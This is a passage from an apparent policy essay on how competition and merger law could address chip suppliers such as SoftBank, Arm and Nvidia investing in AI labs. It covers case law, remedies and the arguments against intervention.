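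Section 8 of the same act stops one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing companies, with exceptions when their competing sales are small. The authorities also apply it when an investor sends a different representative to each board. The section doesn't cover a supplier and its customer, so a SoftBank executive could legally join the boards of both Arm and OpenAI unless the two began selling competing products.

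In Britain, the CMA can review a deal that gives an investor material influence. It usually presumes such influence above 25% of the votes, may investigate stakes of 15% or more, and only occasionally looks at smaller ones. In 2020 it found that a 16% stake in the food delivery company Deliveroo, together with a board seat, was enough to give Amazon material influence, but it cleared the deal. The CMA also takes contracts into account. Its *Full text decision* on Microsoft and OpenAI considered Microsoft's role as OpenAI's supplier of computing, including the right of first refusal on new capacity that replaced part of Microsoft's exclusivity in January 2025. The CMA might consider SoftBank's influence as OpenAI's landlord in the same way.

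The European Union's merger rules are narrower and apply only to an investor who gains decisive influence, for example through a veto over a company's budget, business plan or senior managers. According to The Decoder, Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said the Commission had ended its merger review of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI because Microsoft had not gained lasting control. In 2014 the Commission proposed covering smaller stakes but dropped the idea. It had already run into this limit when it blocked the airline Ryanair from taking over Aer Lingus but could not make Ryanair sell the nearly 30% it owned. The British authority later ordered Ryanair to cut that stake to 5%.

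The EU did review a much smaller deal between SoftBank and OpenAI. The two companies jointly control SB OAI Japan, which sells OpenAI's products to Japanese companies, so they had to notify the Commission. It approved the venture on 4 May 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *EU Commission received notification of OpenAI OpCo, SoftBank Group Corp* (2026) describes OpenAI's operating company as controlled by the OpenAI Foundation. On that view, SoftBank's $64.6 billion investment in OpenAI itself falls outside the EU's merger rules.

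German law covers more minority stakes. Its competition authority reviews purchases of 25% or more, and also smaller ones that give the buyer "competitively significant influence". In 2008 it prohibited the Austrian company A-TEC's 13.75% stake in a German copper producer, Norddeutsche Affinerie. A-TEC could have blocked major decisions with that stake because so few other shareholders attended meetings. SoftBank's stake in OpenAI is about the same size but gives it no vote on directors, so the authority would need to find another source of influence, such as a contract.

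The table applies these tests to an investor that controls a chip designer and buys a 13% stake in a lab through ordinary voting shares. The last column adds a board seat and a veto over the lab's budget. The table omits the minimum sales that some of these laws also require.

| Law | 13% of the votes only | 13% plus board seat and budget veto |
|---|---|---|
| US section 7 | Applies if harm is likely, unless the investor is passive | Applies if harm is likely |
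| US premerger notification | Investor must notify | Investor must notify |
| US section 8 | Does not apply | Applies only if the two companies compete |
| UK material influence | Probably not | Very likely |
| EU decisive influence | No | Yes, because of the veto |
| German competitively significant influence | Possibly | Yes |

### How SoftBank got approval to buy Ampere

SoftBank's purchase of Ampere clearly needed approval because it was a full takeover, unlike its investment in OpenAI. Ampere licensed Arm's technology and competed with other licensees, and Arm already owned 8.08% of it, according to SoftBank Group's *Acquisition of Ampere Computing Holdings LLC* (2025). SoftBank would therefore own both Arm and a processor company that could benefit if Arm treated other licensees badly.

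*SoftBank’s Ampere Takeover Faces Closer Scrutiny From FTC* (Bloomberg, 2025) reported in July 2025, citing unnamed sources, that the FTC had opened an in-depth investigation of the deal. The agency does this by sending a "second request" for more information, which only a small portion of deals receive. It ended the review early, on 12 November (Sisco, 2025, *SoftBank’s $6.5 Billion Deal for Chip Firm Ampere Wins FTC Nod*), and SoftBank completed the purchase on 25 November. The FTC announced no conditions, and it normally publishes binding settlements for public comment, so SoftBank almost certainly didn't have to accept any.

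The FTC didn't explain its decision, but Ampere's size was probably one reason. Its revenue fell from $151.8 million in 2022 to $16.5 million in 2024, when it had an operating loss of $511 million. SoftBank paid nearly 400 times its 2024 revenue. Few customers could have depended on Ampere's processors, so the FTC would have had trouble showing that the purchase threatened competition in the near future.

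SoftBank's purchase of Ampere mainly brought it about 1,000 engineers, who could later help Arm compete with its own licensees. Arm presented its first processor four months after the purchase, and by May 2026 the press was reporting an FTC inquiry into Arm. The FTC's review of the purchase was probably its best chance to get Arm to promise fair treatment of its licensees, because a buyer waiting to close a deal may accept terms that a company under investigation would fight in court for years.

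SoftBank also needed approval from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which examines foreign purchases for security risks. CFIUS keeps its decisions confidential, but it presumably approved the deal, perhaps with private conditions, since SoftBank completed it. In Britain, the National Security and Investment Act requires anyone buying more than 25% of a company working on AI or computing hardware to get government approval first. SoftBank's purchase of Graphcore almost certainly fell under this law, but the government has not publicly explained how it assessed the risks.

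CFIUS can also review a small foreign stake in a company with sensitive technology, such as a 13% stake in an American lab, if the investor gets a board seat, an observer seat or access to confidential technical information. But it has no power over American investors, so it cannot review Nvidia's, Microsoft's or Amazon's stakes in OpenAI.

### A chip merger that split the FTC

The clearest recent evidence of what American authorities will do about a chip supplier comes from quantum computing. In January 2026 IonQ, which develops quantum computers, agreed to buy SkyWater, which manufactures chips for IonQ and several of its competitors. FTC staff negotiated conditions with IonQ that would have protected those competitors. Ferguson (2026), in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, lists the main ones:

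- equal access to SkyWater's chips and services
- barriers to stop key employees from working on both IonQ's projects and its competitors'
- help for customers who wanted to move to another manufacturer
- arbitration of disputes, an outside monitor and protection for whistleblowers

FTC Chairman Ferguson expected any harm to be temporary because customers could move to other factories within a few years. Until then, IonQ could delay competitors' chips or learn their plans. A senior Pentagon official also wanted a guarantee of supply, according to Semafor's *Pentagon loses pressure campaign to restrict quantum merger*.

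The other commissioner, Mark Meador, disagreed. He argued in *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (2026) that SkyWater had only eight quantum customers at the end of 2025 and that competitors could use other manufacturers. The federal merger guidelines presume that a supplier with a share above 50% is large enough to cause concern, and courts have rarely worried about exclusive deals that close off less than 30% to 40% of a market. Meador thought SkyWater's share was far below either level.

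The FTC had only two members because President Trump had fired two Democrats and a Republican had left. A tied vote is not enough to challenge a merger, according to WilmerHale's *The FTC’s Decision to Close Its Investigation in IonQ/SkyWater* (2026). IonQ completed the purchase without any of the conditions it had negotiated. Even if the FTC deadlocks, state attorneys general can ask a court to stop a merger, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026).

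Ferguson would have preferred a settlement partly because the government seldom wins cases against vertical mergers. Since 2017, it has taken five such mergers to court and lost all but one. In several of the losses, the companies had made promises of their own, such as AT&T's offer to let television distributors take disputes to arbitration. The judges treated these promises as evidence that the mergers would do little harm. A company that expects to win this way has less reason to accept conditions that the government can enforce.

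Enforcement also changes with the administration. The Biden administration mostly avoided settlements, according to Akin Gump's *Transparency In Merger Enforcement* (2026), and the Trump administration has used them again. Conditions like those Ferguson wanted may therefore depend on who holds office when a deal is reviewed.

### Illumina, Grail and promises to supply

The government's one success was against Illumina, the dominant maker of machines that read DNA. In August 2021, Illumina paid about $7 billion for Grail, a company it had founded and later spun off. Grail was developing a blood test for many cancers. The case is an unusually close parallel to a chip supplier owning an AI lab, because Grail's competitors needed Illumina's machines to develop their own tests.

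Illumina offered its American cancer-testing customers a 12-year supply contract, the Open Offer, that promised them the same prices and access to machines and services that Grail received. The FTC still ordered Illumina to sell Grail in 2023. It found that Illumina could still help Grail by withholding new technology from competitors or giving them worse service, and that Illumina stood to earn much more from selling Grail's tests than from supplying competitors. It also found that Illumina had given Grail special prices when it previously owned the company. According to MedCity News, the FTC also objected that such promises offer only temporary protection and cost more to monitor than a sale.

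An appeals court agreed in December 2023 that the merger threatened competition, but it sent the case back because the FTC had judged the Open Offer too strictly. The FTC had required Illumina to show that its promises would remove all the harm, when Illumina needed to show only that any remaining harm would not be substantial. Days later, Illumina announced that it would sell Grail, and it completed the separation in June 2024.

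*FTC v. Illumina/Grail* (2024), an article on the blog Truth on the Market, calls the result a loss for consumers and emphasises that the court had objected to how the FTC dismissed Illumina's offer. The European Commission had also prohibited the deal in September 2022, but the EU's highest court ruled two years later that the Commission had no authority to review it.

The case doesn't settle whether supply promises work, because European orders kept Grail separate from Illumina during the dispute, so Illumina's promise was never tested with the two companies running together. The merger of the concert promoter Live Nation with Ticketmaster is better evidence. The US government approved it in 2010 on the condition that Live Nation not punish venues for using other ticket sellers. In 2019 the Justice Department said Live Nation had repeatedly broken that condition. A court extended the conditions,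 and in 2024 the department sued to break up the company.

Promises about chips might be harder to enforce than promises about concert tickets, because a chip designer may never learn that a supplier gave its own engineers better help, whereas a venue knows when it has lost a concert.

### Matching the remedy to the harm

No single remedy deals with both main objections to joint ownership, that owners might shut out competitors and that they might direct the labs.

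| Remedy | Harm it addresses | How it could come about |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing on equal terms | Refusing or overcharging competitors | Settlement or court order |
| Information barriers | Misuse of customers' plans | Settlement or court order |
| Limits on shared directors | Competitors coordinating through their boards | Section 8, or a broader law |
| Non-voting shares | Investors directing a lab | Settlement, or the lab's own rules |
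| Disclosure of supply and investment terms | Hidden favouritism | Requests from authorities, or a new law |
| Separation of ownership | The owner's motive to favour its own company | Court order or a new law |
| Publicly funded compute | Dependence on a few suppliers | Government spending |
| Trust or foundation that appoints directors | Shareholders choosing a lab's leaders | The lab's own rules, or a deal with state officials |

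A rule requiring Arm to license on equal terms would help most against the harm that Qualcomm alleges. To be enforceable, the rule would need to cover things a monitor can measure. For example, it could require Arm to give licensees new core designs and compliance tests on the same day its own chip team gets them. A general promise of "fair" treatment would be much easier to evade.

The penalty has to be large, because officials won't detect every breach. In the earlier example of a supplier that sells its own chips, each refusal costs the supplier 20 and brings in 40, a net gain of 20. If officials detect one refusal in four, a fine F deters the supplier only if

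F / 4 > 20, so F > 80

The fine must be more than four times what the supplier gains from a refusal. If officials caught only one breach in ten, the fine would have to exceed 200. Delays and poor technical help are the hardest breaches to detect, so they would need the largest fines.

An information barrier would keep Arm's engineers from using what they learn about a licensee's processor to design Arm's own. It would work less well for senior executives, because Rene Haas, as Arm's chief executive, has to decide both what Arm sells and how it treats licensees. Separating the managers of the licensing and chip businesses would reduce the problem, although they would still report to him. With that separation, Arm would also lose some of the knowledge that makes its designs useful to many customers.

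Limits on shared directors would currently have little effect on SoftBank, which appoints nobody to OpenAI's board. They matter more for Google, whose models compete with Anthropic's. Section 8 of the Clayton Act would generally prevent a Google executive from joining Anthropic's board, but it doesn't stop Google from receiving confidential information under a supply contract. Congress could extend the law to suppliers and customers, but that would prevent some useful directors from serving, and the companies could still share plans under a contract.

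Non-voting shares stop an investor from voting on a lab's managers, but they do almost nothing to prevent foreclosure. SoftBank controls the votes at Arm, so it could have Arm refuse a chip licence to one of OpenAI's rivals. It would profit through its share of OpenAI's value, whether or not its OpenAI shares carried votes. To make foreclosure less likely, an authority would have to limit the size of SoftBank's stake in OpenAI or its control of Arm.

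Disclosure could show whether Nvidia favours the labs it invests in. Nvidia and its competitors could report order dates, delivery dates, prices and financing terms to an authority, which could compare how similar customers were treated. The authority should probably keep the prices confidential. In 1993, Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that buyers of concrete actually paid. Prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year, apparently because suppliers could see one another's discounts and stopped undercutting them.

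Forcing SoftBank to sell its OpenAI shares would remove its motive to use Arm to help OpenAI, but that would be a drastic remedy for a harm that has not appeared. Arm would also still have its own processors to sell. That may have been its motive for interfering in Qualcomm's dealings with Meta, which a jury found in October 2026 that it had done. Protecting Qualcomm through separate ownership would require splitting Arm's licensing business from its chip business.

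Publicly funded compute would help researchers and small companies that can't get investment from a supplier. Marciniak argues that enforcing competition law is necessary but not enough, and that universities need enough computing, though not unlimited amounts, to check companies' claims without relying on those companies. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, for example, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about as powerful as an H100. That's about 0.3% of Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025. Isambard-AI could support independent safety research but not a competitor to OpenAI. The government also had to buy the chips from Nvidia, and each one contains an Arm-based processor.

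Marciniak also calls for interoperability, which makes it easier to move between providers. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required cloud companies to help customers switch, and it is due to ban switching charges from January 2027. These rules reduce dependence on a single cloud provider, but they don't make software written for Nvidia's chips run on other companies' chips.

A trust or foundation that appoints a lab's directors is the strongest protection against shareholders who want to direct the lab. OpenAI has a foundation and Anthropic has a trust, though the independence of both is uncertain. Officials could require the OpenAI Foundation and the company to have separate boards, and could require Anthropic to publish all the terms of its trust. Neither step would limit a supplier's power to delay chip deliveries.

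### The case for leaving these companies alone

Opponents of intervention say strict rules would discourage investment. An investor who might have to sell at a bad time, or give competitors the benefits of a new chip, will spend less on developing the chip. This argument is strongest for Arm's accelerator, which SoftBank is funding before it has any confirmed sales. It is weaker for OpenAI's shares, because OpenAI has many other investors. A rule requiring equal treatment of licensees would let SoftBank keep all its shares.

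Rules on Arm could also protect Nvidia from a new competitor. If Arm had to wait for its licensees before using its newest designs, its chips might arrive late and the large cloud companies might buy more from Nvidia. Regulators could avoid much of this problem by requiring equal access to the instruction set and core designs while letting Arm keep its accelerator to itself. Licensees have not depended on Arm for accelerators, so they would lose nothing they have now.

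Meador objected to the IonQ conditions, arguing that officials should not intervene in a fast-changing market on weak evidence. He noted that the harm would be brief, that SkyWater's customers could protect themselves through contracts, and that new factories were coming. AI changes at least as fast. In late 2025, for instance, a regulator worried about Microsoft's hold over OpenAI's computing might have designed rules for an exclusive arrangement that the companies themselves ended a few months later.

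But the result of Meador's tests for Arm depends partly on how an authority defines the market. Arm's share is above the 50% level in phones and, by its own count, at the largest cloud companies, and its customers would need years to replace their processors. Its share of the whole server market is below 50%, though, so an authority that defined the market broadly could reasonably decide that Arm's share was too small for concern.

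The last objection is that restrictions would help foreign competitors, especially in China, where Alibaba already both designs chips and trains models. Both FTC commissioners cited American leadership in their views on IonQ. Meador thought the merger might speed up American research, while Ferguson feared that IonQ could delay other American companies and then fail itself. If Arm or Nvidia held back several labs to help one, the country would likewise depend on that lab's success.
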